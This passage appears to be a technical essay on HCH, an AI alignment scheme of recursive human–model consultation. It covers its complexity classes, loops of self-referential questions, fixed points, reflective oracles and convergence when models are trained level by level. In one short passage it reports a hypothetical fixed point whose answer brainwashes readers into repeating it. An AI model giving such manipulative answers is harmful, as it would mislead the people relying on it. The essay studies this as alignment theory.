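| p:0 | none | state a, blank |
| p:1 | p:0, p:0:−1, p:0:1 | state b, blank |
| p:1:−1 | p:0 | 1 |
| p:2 | p:1, p:1:−1, p:1:1 | state c, 1 |
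| p:3 | p:2, p:2:−1, p:2:1 | accept |
| p | p:3 | accept |

To answer p:2, the person learns from p:1 that the machine was in state b with a blank under its head. By the machine's rule, the head then moved left, so they need the symbol that was to its left, which is p:1:−1. The copy who receives p:1:−1 asks for p:0 and works out that the machine wrote 1 in its first cell and then moved right. That cell is now just to the left of the head, so the answer is 1. If the head hadn't just written in that cell, the copy would have asked what was there one step earlier.

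Hubinger's written rule has a small error here. It returns the blank that the head found in the cell instead of the 1 that the head wrote there, so a person who followed it literally would reject. The error is easy to fix because the person already knows which symbol the machine wrote. Yang and colleagues return the written symbol in a later version of the construction, which numbers cells from a fixed point on the tape instead of from the head. They also fill the starting cells with the input.

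Every subquestion has a smaller i, and questions with i = 0 need no help, so all of the questions are well-founded. In this example p has height 4, so its answer settles by depth 5. If a machine's exact running time isn't known, the top person can ask about a time by which it will certainly have stopped, because the machine stays in its final state after stopping.

The tree repeats a lot of work. Simulating these three steps takes 25 people, who between them answer only 13 different questions. In Yang and colleagues' version, the number of calls can grow in proportion to 4ᵗ for a computation of t steps. If t is exponential in the length of the problem, the total is doubly exponential. Saving and reusing answers reduces this to a single exponential. The repetition doesn't affect Hubinger's result, which concerns the answers an optimal model gives and not the computation needed to find them.

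### How much each depth allows

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, meaning that HCH can solve at least these problems. Matching upper bounds are easy to work out if the person always gives the same answer to the same question and set of replies, every message in the tree is no longer than some fixed polynomial in the length of the original problem, and the base table is simple, such as "no idea" in every row.

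With a fixed number of levels, HCH can solve only problems in P. Each person has time to ask only a polynomial number of subquestions, so the tree contains a polynomial number of people and an ordinary computer can simulate them all in polynomial time.

If the number of levels can grow polynomially with the length of the problem, HCH can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. A computer can simulate the tree one branch at a time, storing only the notes of the people on the path from the top to the person currently working. When a person replies, the computer keeps the reply and erases that person's notes. The simulation therefore takes polynomial memory, even though the tree may contain exponentially many people.

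Polynomial depth reaches all of PSPACE because every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten in polynomial time as a logical formula that HCH can evaluate with one level per variable. The formula has the form "for every value of x₁, there is a value of x₂ such that…", where each variable is true or false. The person asks about the formula once with x₁ set to true and once with it set to false, and answers yes only if both replies are yes. The next copy does the same for x₂ but needs just one yes. Once every variable has a value, a copy can check the formula directly. This is like a two-player game such as chess, with players taking turns to set variables, but each variable is set only once.

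With exponentially many levels, HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXP. The p:i strategy solves every problem in EXP, and HCH can solve no others because a computer can simulate it in exponential time. Messages of polynomial length allow only exponentially many different questions, so the computer can write out the complete answer table for each depth in turn, looking up the answers to the person's subquestions in the previous table. Filling exponentially many rows exponentially many times still takes exponential time. Going deeper adds nothing for well-founded questions, because their height is always smaller than the number of possible questions.

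Yang and colleagues prove a similar upper bound for a broad class of systems in which language models call themselves. They also give a second proof that deep recursion reaches EXP, and this proof closely resembles the chess example. Each question asks whether a particular player can win from a given situation. The copy asks the same question about the two possible next situations. It needs one yes if it is that player's turn and two if it is the opponent's. Every line of play must end, so no situation can recur within one, and there are at most as many levels as possible situations.

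However, their models can solve every problem in PSPACE even with a fixed number of levels, because a single copy can keep making calls with no time limit. In HCH, each person has limited time, so a long computation requires a deep tree.

### What happens without a limit on messages

If messages can be as long as necessary, and people have enough time to read them, no general method can tell whether a tree will end. A person can simulate any Turing machine by putting its whole tape into the question, even if the tape keeps growing. The tree then ends if and only if the machine stops. A method that could always tell whether such a tree ends would therefore solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

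With Christiano's one-gigabyte limit on questions, it is decidable in principle whether the tree ends, provided the person always responds to the same question in the same way. If the tree still hasn't ended after as many levels as there are possible questions, some question must have led back to itself, and the chain will never end. But a gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so there are around 2 to the power of 8 billion possible questions. In practice, it's much easier to give the person a counter than to search for loops afterwards.

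Strong HCH with pointers avoids the limit on message length, because a person can follow references to a Turing machine tape of any size and change only the part near the head. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* shows that strong HCH with pointers can therefore solve every *decidable* problem, meaning every problem for which some algorithm always stops with the right answer.

### What the results imply for trained systems

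All of Hubinger's results assume an optimal model, which no training process is likely to produce. Shah made this point in a draft newsletter summary he posted in the comments, and added that real people can't solve arbitrary polynomial-time problems either. He still thought the exercise was worthwhile, because researchers who train AI systems by trial and error have more reason to trust an algorithm if it has been proved to work under ideal conditions, even though those conditions never hold in practice.

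Another commenter argued that optimal models for HCH and similar proposals would have to solve problems outside P, which no machine people can physically build could do. If so, no real machine could behave like the optimal model. The existing safety arguments are about optimal models, so they wouldn't show that the systems people actually train are safe.

One participant replied that this argument takes the mathematics too literally. P stands for whatever the human can do, so the first premise would mean that people can't build machines to solve problems they can't solve themselves. The participant added that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed resources. A person can solve a small enough example of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. Another participant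 noted that ordinary computers can also run algorithms for problems outside P, but these take impossibly long on large inputs.

Hubinger described the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory. He accepted that arguments about optimal models don't automatically carry over to real ones, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news. It meant researchers would need safety guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal. Another comment questioned how informative the analogy was, since nobody expects people in a real system to simulate Turing machines. A proof based on how people would actually split up problems would be more convincing.

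The revision from PSPACE to EXP strengthens one part of the troubling argument. The original version relied on PSPACE being larger than P, which almost all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The revised version relies on EXP being larger than P, which is a theorem. If the person follows the p:i strategy for one of the hardest problems in EXP, no model that answers in polynomial time can match HCH on every input. This limitation depends on the person's strategy and the size of the problem. A trained model could still match HCH on questions with small trees, or on questions with a much quicker route to the same answer.

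## Loops, endless regress and questions about the machine's own answer

A question that isn't well-founded can start an endless chain of subquestions. As levels are added, its answer may still settle, or it may keep changing forever. Yes/no questions are enough to show both cases. Suppose the person never acts at random and answers "no" to every question when working unaided, so every row of the base table contains "no".

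### Four questions with no end

To answer the question "Will the machine answer yes to this question?", the person puts the same question to the machine. Whether the reply is "yes" or "no", the honest answer is the same as the reply, so the person copies it, as they did when they passed on 51 × 5019 unchanged.

The result is different if one word changes and the question becomes "Will the machine answer no to this question?" The person uses the same method, but answering honestly now means saying "yes" whenever the machine replies "no", and "no" whenever it replies "yes".

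Loops can also involve ordinary subjects. A forum post about HCH imagines someone who responds to a question about malaria vaccines by starting a copy to think about anti-malarial drugs, and vice versa. To turn this into yes/no questions, suppose a health fund can afford only one of the two. When asked whether the fund should buy one, the person asks the machine whether the fund should buy the other, then gives the opposite answer.

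A chain can also go on forever without repeating a question. Suppose the person has to say whether any power of two from 2ᵏ upwards ends in 0. They work out 2ᵏ and say "yes" if it ends in 0. Otherwise they ask about the powers from 2ᵏ⁺¹ upwards and copy the reply. The chain never ends, because the last digits of powers of two cycle through 2, 4, 8 and 6, and the person hasn't noticed this.

| Question | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Fixed points |
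|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the machine answer yes to this question? | no | no | no | no | no | "yes" or "no" |
| Will the machine answer no to this question? | no | yes | no | yes | no | none |
| Should the fund buy vaccines? Should it buy drugs? | no, no | yes, yes | no, no | yes, yes | no, no | "yes, no" or "no, yes" |
| Does any power of two from 2ᵏ upwards end in 0? | no | no | no | no | no | "yes" for every k, or "no" for every k |

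The two questions about the machine's own answer resemble the sentences "This sentence is true" and "This sentence is not true". The first can consistently be called either true or false, but the second, which philosophers call the liar, can't consistently be called either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) describes an approach that Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed independently. The approach starts with a guess about which sentences are true, works out which would be true if the guess were right, and uses the result as the next guess. The liar switches between true and false at every stage. F revises an answer table in the same way.

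A single liar-like question leaves F with no fixed point, because J = F(J) has to hold for every question. Strictly speaking, the fixed-point reading then gives no answer even to 300 × 5019, which depth-n HCH gets right from depth 1 onwards. Allowing random answers solves this, since a machine that answers "yes" half the time satisfies the equation.

The malaria questions have two fixed points, but adding levels doesn't reach either. At depth 1, each copy hears that the fund shouldn't buy the other treatment, so it says "yes". At depth 2, each copy hears "yes" and says "no". If the base table had "yes" for vaccines and "no" for drugs, the answers would stay the same at every depth.

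The answer about powers of two is correct only because the base answer is "no". A table with "yes" for every k is also a fixed point. Each copy says "yes" because the next one did, even though no copy finds a power that ends in 0.

This last chain also needs messages that can grow without limit, because k keeps getting longer. Under Christiano's one-gigabyte limit, every endless chain must eventually repeat a question.

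Endless chains can produce paradoxes without loops, but not in HCH. The philosopher Stephen Yablo described an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* explains that every sentence on the list is paradoxical. To copy this construction, a person would have to ask infinitely many questions. If each person has time for only finitely many and no question can lead back to itself, F has at least one fixed point. For any finite stretch of the chain, choosing arbitrary answers for everything beyond it and working backwards always gives consistent answers for the stretch, and König's lemma extends them to the whole chain.

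### Why the answer tables must eventually repeat

A commenter on the malaria post pointed out that with finitely many messages, the sequence of answer tables must end in a cycle. If there are N possible questions and A possible answers, there are Aᴺ possible tables. Depths 0 through Aᴺ produce Aᴺ + 1 tables, so at least two must be identical. Each table determines the next, so the same tables follow both, and the sequence repeats from there.

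The commenter warned that reaching the cycle can take a very long time. The cycle itself can also be as long as the bound allows. Suppose there are three questions, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the person has these habits:

- When asked X₁, they put X₁ to the machine and say the opposite.
- When asked X₂, they put X₁ and X₂ to the machine. They reverse the reply to X₂ if the reply to X₁ is "yes", and copy it otherwise.
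- When asked X₃, they put all three to the machine. They reverse the reply to X₃ if the replies to X₁ and X₂ are both "yes", and copy it otherwise.

If "yes" stands for 1 and "no" for 0, each new level adds one to a three-digit binary number. If every row starts at "no", the number goes from 000 through all eight possibilities to 111 and then returns to 000. With thirty questions of this kind, the answers would take 2³⁰ levels, more than a billion, to repeat. The answer to the thirtieth would stay at "no" for the first 536,870,911 levels and then change, so an answer that looks settled after a million levels may still change later.

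If messages can grow, the tables may never repeat. In the chain about powers of two, the depth-n answer to the first question is the base answer to the question n steps later. Suppose the base answer is "yes" only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Then the first question gets "yes" at exactly those depths, and the pattern never cycles because the gaps keep growing.

### Counting the reversals in a loop

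When every answer is "yes" or "no", depth-n HCH is a *Boolean network*, a collection of two-valued items, each with a rule for computing its next value from the current ones. Biologists use such networks to model genes that switch one another on and off, so the mathematics of their loops is well developed.

*Boolean automata isolated cycles and tangential double-cycles dynamics* (Demongeot, Melliti and colleagues, 2022) describes a single loop of n items, where each item copies or reverses the one before it. After n levels, every answer has travelled once around the loop. If the number of reversals is even, each answer comes back unchanged, so the tables repeat after n levels or sooner, and there are two fixed points. If the number is odd, each answer comes back reversed, so there is no fixed point and the tables take up to 2n levels to repeat.

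The malaria loop has two reversals. Suppose the person still reverses the reply when asked about drugs but copies it when asked about vaccines, which leaves one reversal. The answers about vaccines and drugs then run "no, no", "no, yes", "yes, yes", "yes, no" and back to "no, no", repeating every four levels. Neither question refers to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) makes the same point about liar cycles, in which two speakers comment on each other's statements. Banning questions that mention their own answers would therefore not prevent these cycles.

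In a single loop, extra levels never bring the answers closer to a fixed point. A loop of ten questions with no reversals has 1,024 possible base tables. The answers settle for only two of them, all "yes" and all "no", and cycle forever for the other 1,022.

This result depends on updating every row at once, as F does. Demongeot and colleagues also consider updating one row at a time. If the rows are updated in random order, a loop with an even number of reversals eventually reaches one of its fixed points. In the original malaria loop, updating the vaccines row first gives "yes" for vaccines and leaves "no" for drugs, while updating the drugs row first does the opposite. A model that learns some answers before others might therefore settle where depth-n HCH doesn't, on answers that depend on the order of training. A loop with an odd number of reversals doesn't settle under either kind of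 updating.

Most people would consult the replies to more than one question, so the loops overlap. A link between two questions then counts as a reversal if changing the reply to one from "no" to "yes" can change the person's answer to the other from "yes" to "no". Richard (2015), in *Fixed points and connections between positive and negative cycles in Boolean networks*, gives two theorems, which he credits mainly to Aracena. They show that there is at most one fixed point if no loop has an even number of reversals, and at least one if no loop has an odd number. *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network from a positive feedback vertex set* (2020) adds that if no loop has an even number of reversals and a fixed point exists, the network behaves as if it had no loops, so every base table leads to that fixed point.

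These conditions aren't necessary for the answers to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three sentences, which translate into three questions:

- X: Will the machine answer yes to Y or Z?
- Y: Will the machine answer yes to X?
- Z: Will the machine answer no to X?

The loop between X and Y has no reversals, and the loop between X and Z has one. From depth 1 onwards, exactly one of Y and Z gets "yes", so X gets "yes" from depth 2. From depth 3, Y gets "yes" and Z gets "no". Any base table leads to these answers, which are the only fixed point. The running tree still never ends, because the person asked X has to consult Y, and the person asked Y has to consult X.

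### When the limit exists

When there are finitely many messages and the person doesn't act at random, a question has a limit if and only if its answer is the same in every table of the final cycle. All questions have limits if and only if that cycle contains just one table, which is then a fixed point of F. The limit may still depend on the base table, as it does when the person copies every reply.

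If only some questions have limits, those limits can be misleading. Suppose we add the question "Does the machine give different answers about vaccines and drugs?" to the malaria example, and the person answers it by asking about both and comparing the replies. Starting from "no" in every row, the two replies are the same at every depth, so the answer is always "no", and that is its limit. But the answer is "yes" in both fixed points, because in each of them the machine recommends exactly one treatment.

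With infinitely many messages, every question can have a limit even though no single depth settles them all. The revision-theory entry describes an endless series of sentences in which the first is always true and each later one states that the one before it is true. In HCH, the person would answer "yes" to question 0 and, for question k, ask question k − 1 and copy the reply. Question k settles at depth k + 1, so at any finite depth some later questions have not settled. The table of limits is still a fixed point, because each answer depends on only finitely many others.

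### Passing down the earlier questions

Vaniver suggested giving each person a list of the earlier questions. Anyone about to repeat their own question, or ask one on the list, could then be required to answer unaided instead. ArtInt, a textbook website, describes the same check for programs that prove statements by working backwards. The program keeps a set of ancestors for each statement, and the proof fails if a statement appears among its own ancestors.

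The table shows how this remedy and two others affect the four examples. In the first alternative, each person passes down a count of how many times someone has divided the question, and a person who receives the maximum count answers unaided. The second keeps the list, but a person who finds a repetition replies "no progress" instead of guessing.

| Question | List of earlier questions | Maximum count of 10 | Maximum count of 11 | List with "no progress" |
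|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the machine answer yes? | no | no | no | no progress |
| Will the machine answer no? | no | no | yes | no progress |
| Vaccines? Drugs? | yes, yes | no, no | yes, yes | no progress for both |
| Powers of two | never ends | no | no | never ends |

The list ends every loop but doesn't make the answers consistent. When the top question is about vaccines, the copy asked about drugs sees that it can't go back to vaccines and says "no", so the top person recommends vaccines. When the top question is about drugs, the top person recommends drugs for the same reason. The fund therefore gets advice to buy both, although it can afford only one.

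This is possible because adding history to a question, like adding a level number, makes it a different question. Here "Should the fund buy drugs?" gets "yes", but "Should the fund buy drugs? (Asked while deciding about vaccines.)" gets "no". With finitely many original questions, every question with a history attached is well-founded, so the three readings of HCH give the same answers. But those answers belong to a new consultation map and need not be a fixed point of the old one. A sensible person who saw the loop could instead ask one question that compares vaccines and drugs directly.

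The extra rows also make saved answers less useful. With ten original questions, each could arrive with any of 986,410 lists of the others, so the table grows from ten rows to almost ten million. Passing down an unordered set, as ArtInt does, reduces this to 5,120 rows. Ought proposes a command called "reflect", which gives a person a pointer to the computation, possibly including the questions above them. Someone who never opens the pointer behaves the same whatever it contains, so Ought's system could reuse their answer. But anyone checking for a loop has to learn something about the history. Weak HCH has no pointers, so each message must contain the whole list, and people must spend some of their time reading it.

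### Counting subdivisions

A count is much shorter than a list and needs only one row for each combination of question and number. If the count has a maximum, it also stops chains that never repeat, such as the one about powers of two, and loops that go unnoticed because each copy words the question differently. Without a maximum, the count stops a chain or loop only if someone decides that the number has become too high.

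The maximum depth determines which column of the depth table applies. For the liar-like question and the malaria pair, a maximum of 10 gives "no" and a maximum of 11 gives "yes", and there is no reason to prefer one to the other. A maximum can also stop work on a question that was progressing well. ArtInt recommends finding a quantity that shrinks at every step, as the number of remaining moves does in the chess example. Such a quantity ends the chain without an arbitrary cutoff, but the person has to find one that suits the problem.

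### Reporting that no progress is possible

Replying "no progress", which Vaniver also suggested, doesn't end a chain by itself. If everyone waits for a reply before reporting, nobody makes the first report, so a list or a count must trigger it. A "no progress" reply also differs from the no-answer value, which marks the absence of any reply.

The advantage of a "no progress" reply is that the asker knows the attempt failed. The top person in the malaria example could then compare the treatments by their cost per life saved, whereas a bare "no" from below would have looked like a considered judgement. The liar-like question also gains a fixed point if the person passes "no progress" on unchanged. So do the other three examples, but they keep their old fixed points too, so the new reply doesn't make the solution unique.

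This approach loses some definite answers. In the example of X, Y and Z, suppose the person passes "no progress" on whenever they can't reach a conclusion. If all three rows start with "no progress", they stay that way, even though every yes/no base table leads to "yes" for X and Y and "no" for Z. The revision-theory entry raises the same objection to most theories that call problematic sentences neither true nor false. In this example, ordinary reasoning reaches stable answers that those theories lose.

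### Repeated positions in chess

In chess, the sensible answer to a loop is a draw, and the rules supply it. *Implementing our considered judgment* warns that someone who doesn't realise a game can loop may create a cycle that could be "incorrectly assigned any value". In perpetual check, for example, White can check the king forever without trapping it. Suppose the person says that White wins from one position because White wins from the next, and so on back to the first position. A table that lists "White wins" for every position in the loop is a fixed point, even though White never reaches checkmate.

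The remedy is to pass down the positions already reached and call any repetition a draw. The actual rules let a player claim a draw only when a position occurs for the third time, but stopping at the first repetition doesn't change who can force a win from the starting position. If White can force checkmate, White can get closer to it with every move and so never needs to repeat a position.

No such rule exists for most questions. The person could treat every repeated question as if the machine had replied "no". The answer to "Will the machine answer no to this question?" would then be "yes", and the fund would buy neither treatment. A standard reply of "yes" would reverse both results. Neither reply would end the search through powers of two, because it never repeats a question.

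Even in chess, calling a repetition a draw makes it unsafe to reuse answers. Suppose White can give checkmate from position R but instead detours through position P, from which play has to return to R. If someone is asked about P after R has occurred, they report a draw, because returning to R would be a repetition. If someone is asked about P at the start of a game, they report a win, because White can go to R and give checkmate. Saving the first answer under P alone would therefore give the second person's question the wrong answer. Chess programmers call this the graph history interaction problem. The question about checkmate within k moves avoids it, because the answer depends only on the position and the number of moves left.

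## HCH as a fixed point: one always exists, but there may be many

When every answer must be definite, a loop of questions can leave F with no fixed point. If the machine is allowed to answer at random, J = F(J) has a solution even when questions form loops, provided that Christiano's limits on time and message length hold. But adding levels to the tree may never lead to that solution, and there may be others.

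### A predictor that would satisfy the equation

*Implementing our considered judgment* uses the equation to describe what someone could do with a very good prediction algorithm. The algorithm reads a log of past questions and answers and predicts the next entry. To consult the machine J, a person adds a question to the end of the log and takes the algorithm's prediction as J's answer. For 1% of questions, the person also answers a training question with J's help, then adds that question and their answer to the log.

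If the algorithm predicts perfectly, J answers every question as the person would while consulting J, so J = F(J). Christiano points out that if the training questions are chosen at random, almost all of them will be gibberish, so an algorithm could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. He proposes having the algorithm also predict which questions J will receive, and drawing the training questions from those predictions.

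Better training questions don't determine which solution the algorithm finds. If the person copies the machine's reply to 51 × 5019, the logged answer will match the algorithm's prediction even if the prediction is wrong.

### Why a solution exists

Christiano's post argues in one sentence that a fixed point exists, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The simplest case is one yes/no question. The answer table is then a single number p, the machine's chance of answering "yes", and F(p) is the person's chance of answering "yes" after consulting the machine. Since F(p) is a probability, it is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1. If F(p) has no jumps, it must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 1 inclusive.

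Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions. If a set of points is bounded, includes its edges and contains the straight line between any two of its points, then every continuous map from the set to itself has a fixed point. With N possible questions and A possible answers, an answer table contains N × A probabilities, and each row adds up to 1. The set of all such tables meets the theorem's conditions, since any weighted average of two tables is also a table.

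F is continuous because of the way transcripts work. Let h be the product of the probabilities of the person's own choices in a transcript (Q, q₁, a₁, …, qₖ, aₖ, A), and let J(q, a) be the chance that the machine replies a to q. Then

F(J)(Q, A) = the sum of h × J(q₁, a₁) × … × J(qₖ, aₖ) over all transcripts from Q to A.

This is a polynomial in the entries of J, so a small change in J makes only a small change in F(J).

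Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, with using the same theorem in 1954 to show that a public prediction can still come true when people react to it.

The proof needs a limit on the number of times the person consults the machine. Suppose a person with unlimited time repeats a question until the machine says "yes" and then answers "no". If p is positive, a "yes" eventually arrives, so F(p) = 0. If p is 0, the person waits forever, and if we record an endless wait as "yes", then F(0) = 1. So no value of p solves F(p) = p. A time limit makes F continuous. If the person has time for 30 questions and answers "yes" when all 30 replies are "no", then F(p) = (1 − p)³⁰, and the solution is p ≈ 0.08.

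The formula also assumes that the machine's replies are independent. A row of the table gives the chance of each reply but doesn't determine how often two replies to the same question agree. If the machine drew one reply to each question and repeated it for the rest of the session, F would still be continuous and a solution would still exist, but the solution could be different.

For the liar-like question, F(p) = 1 − p, so 50/50 is the only solution. The person still contradicts every reply they receive, but the equation only requires their overall odds to match the machine's.

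### Infinitely many questions and answers

Without a limit on message length, there are infinitely many possible questions. If each question still has finitely many possible answers, and the person asks a limited number of subquestions, a solution exists by Tychonoff's extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

The equation may have no solution if there are infinitely many possible answers. Suppose a person asked to name a positive whole number puts the same question to the machine and adds 1 to the reply. The person never answers 1, so in any solution the machine never does either. The person therefore never answers 2, and so on for every number, which leaves no possible answer. A limit on the length of answers solves this, because the person eventually reaches a number too long to write and must do something else. If they go back to 1, the solution gives every allowed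 number the same probability.

### Programs that ask about their own outputs

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imagined device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it about whether some program, which may use the same oracle, has a chance greater than p of outputting 1. For programs that are certain to stop, the oracle must answer yes if the chance is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random, with a fresh draw each time. For example, if a program queries whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 on a yes and 1 on a no, the oracle must answer with a fair coin flip.

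The machine in HCH gives the person one sample from a row of its table, whereas a reflective oracle compares a probability with a threshold. A program can work out the probability to any precision by changing the threshold. A person using HCH would have to estimate it by repeating the question and counting the replies.

Because the oracle's answer jumps at the threshold, Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly. Fallenstein and colleagues used a generalisation by Kakutani and Fan that allows a map to have a set of permitted results at some points. They also gave a simpler proof for a finite list of queries whose programs ask only about queries on the list and make a limited number of calls. Each program's chance of outputting 1 is then a polynomial, like the entries of F(J).

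Their results also show that reflective oracles aren't unique. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players, two actions each and rational payoffs corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two players win only by choosing the same action, there are three equilibria: both choose the first action, both choose the second, or each flips a fair coin. The same two programs could reach any of these equilibria, depending on which reflective oracle they used.

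The oracle is even less constrained on programs that never stop. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a definition in which the oracle treats each program as if it outputs 1 with some probability q. This q must be at least the program's real chance of outputting 1 and at most 1 minus its chance of outputting 0. For a program that never outputs anything, q can be any number from 0 to 1. The fixed points of HCH are unconstrained in the same way when everyone passes on the question 51 × 5019 unchanged.

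*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this arbitrary choice as a drawback. It describes an alternative oracle that answers questions about a single predictor. This predictor averages over many programs and leaves out any probability lost to programs that never stop. However, for each output bit, a program must set a maximum number of oracle calls before making any. The paper proves that such a predictor exists, but says it isn't clear whether it is unique.

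Proving that a solution exists also doesn't provide a way to compute one. The 2015 proof for the general case gave no method for constructing an oracle, according to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), which constructs one by searching through approximate oracles. At stage k, an approximation covers only the first k queries and rounds its probabilities to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The search runs the relevant programs for k steps, rejects approximations that contradict the results and extends the rest to stage k + 1. This produces a *limit-computable* oracle: a program can produce guesses that converge to each of its answer probabilities, but nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle to a precision chosen in advance.

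*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this construction to programs with more than two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues used it to model players who learn to predict one another, with the oracle selecting one fixed point that they all share. They found it hard to justify assuming that separate players would use the same oracle. The copies in HCH share a machine by definition, but two separately trained models could still settle on different solutions. Wyeth and colleagues also left open how unique reflective oracles are as a solution to the players' problem.

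### A solution that adding levels doesn't reach

Suppose the question is "Do people disagree about this question?" The person puts it to the machine five times and counts the yeses. If there are k of them, then k(5 − k) of the ten possible pairs of replies disagree. The person answers "yes" with probability

3.2 × k(5 − k)/20.

This is 0 if all the replies agree, 0.64 if they split 4 to 1, and 0.96 if they split 3 to 2.

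If the machine says "yes" with probability p, each pair disagrees with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average value of k(5 − k) is 20p(1 − p). The person's chance of answering "yes" is therefore

F(p) = 3.2p(1 − p).

The two solutions of F(p) = p are 0 and 0.6875. But if the base table's answer is "yes" half the time, the chance of "yes" at depths 1 to 4 is 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995 and 0.5129. It then keeps alternating between about 0.799 at odd depths and 0.513 at even depths.

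The slope of F explains why. At p = 0.6875 the slope is −1.2, so each level multiplies a small error by 1.2 and reverses its sign. Even with a starting value of 0.69, the answers alternate between almost the same two values by depth 30. At p = 0 the slope is 3.2. If the base table's answer is always "no", p stays at 0, but if the answer is "yes" once in a thousand times, the chance of "yes" at depth 6 is 66%.

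Asking more questions can make the sequence even less regular. Suppose the person asks ten times and, after getting k "yes" answers, answers "yes" with probability 3.6 × k(10 − k)/90. Then F(p) = 3.6p(1 − p), a standard example of chaos. For typical starting values, the answers never settle into a repeating pattern, and a tiny change in the base table eventually leads to quite different answers.

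### Mixing several earlier levels

The commenter who pointed out that definite answer tables must eventually repeat also suggested a way to make HCH converge, which is to train each level on a random mix of several earlier levels. In the simplest version, each reply is equally likely to come from either of the last two levels:

Jₙ₊₁ = F(½Jₙ + ½Jₙ₋₁), starting with J₁ = F(J₀).

This works for the person who asks five times, but it fails for a person who is asked, "Will most people answer no to this question?" This second person asks the machine seven times and reports the opposite of the majority answer. The only solution is p = 1/2, where the slope of F is −140/64, or about −2.19. The table gives each person's chance of answering "yes", with and without mixing.

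| Depth | Five questions | Five questions, two levels mixed | Seven questions | Seven questions, two levels mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.728 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.577 | 1 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 0.726 | 0 | 0.892 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.727 | 1 | 0.541 |
| 6 | 0.513 | 0.636 | 0 | 0.106 |
| 7 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 1 | 0.842 |
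| 8 | 0.513 | 0.712 | 0 | 0.557 |

With mixing, the answers in the five-question example approach 0.6875. In the seven-question example, they never converge unless the base table already gives "yes" exactly half the time. A small error near one half grows by about 5% per level on average.

To find when mixing works, suppose that each level uses an equal mix of the last m levels and that F has slope s at the solution. If eₙ is the error at level n, then for small errors

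eₙ₊₁ ≈ s × (eₙ + eₙ₋₁ + … + eₙ₋ₘ₊₁)/m.

These errors shrink to zero if s is between −m and 1. In the seven-question example, mixing three levels is therefore enough for answers near one half to settle. But if the person asks 15 times and reports the opposite of the majority, the slope is about −3.14 and three levels aren't enough. With 29 questions, about as many as fit into 15 minutes at 30 seconds each, the slope is −4.33 and five levels are needed.

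Another option is to average all the earlier levels. Researchers have tried similar averages in *performative prediction*, which studies models whose predictions change the data used to train later models. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) tests averages over the last two rounds, the last four, the most recent half and all rounds so far. In HCH, averaging all earlier levels always leads to a solution when there is only one yes/no question and F is continuous.

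Mixing earlier levels can make the answers settle in many cases, but it can fail with three questions. Suppose a person asked X consults the machine about Y, a person asked Y consults it about Z, and a person asked Z consults it about X. Each asks seven times and reports the opposite of the majority. The only solution has all three answers at 50/50. The averages approach this solution if the base table gives all three questions the same chance of "yes", but for almost every other base table they don't.

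### Many solutions

In the 2018 comments under paulfchristiano's repost, cousin_it asked what the full range of fixed points looks like. cousin_it's examples included an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it, and HCH becoming irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. The second example requires no manipulation, because the claim stays in the table if the person trusts the machine on this point and passes the claim on without checking. A denial of the claim could persist in the same way.

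Even for one yes/no question, the set of solutions can take several forms:

| What the person does with replies to the same question | F(p) | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one reply | p | every value from 0 to 1 |
| Reverses one reply | 1 − p | 1/2 |
| Takes the majority of three replies | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| Asks five times whether people disagree | 3.2p(1 − p) | 0 and 0.6875 |

Taking the majority of three answers is a sensible way to catch slips when each copy multiplies 51 by 5019 independently. If each copy instead asks the same question three times, the vote only makes whichever answer was more common in the base table more likely. With enough levels, a 51% chance of either "yes" or "no" approaches certainty.

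Allowing random answers gives the malaria loop infinitely many solutions in addition to the two definite ones. The machine can recommend vaccines with any probability v, provided it recommends drugs with probability 1 − v. When v is one half and the machine answers independently about each treatment, it recommends buying both a quarter of the time, although the fund can afford only one.

cousin_it also wondered whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point. Christiano's reply, as mentioned earlier, was that people would have to do the work of ruling out bad solutions.

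One habit described in *Implementing our considered judgment* can leave only a single solution. After searching for the best X, the person asks the machine "What is the best X?", even though this is the question they are already answering, and adopts the reply if it is better than their own candidate. Suppose the person's own search finds the best X one time in a thousand, and they can always tell which of two candidates is better. If p is the machine's chance of giving the best X, then

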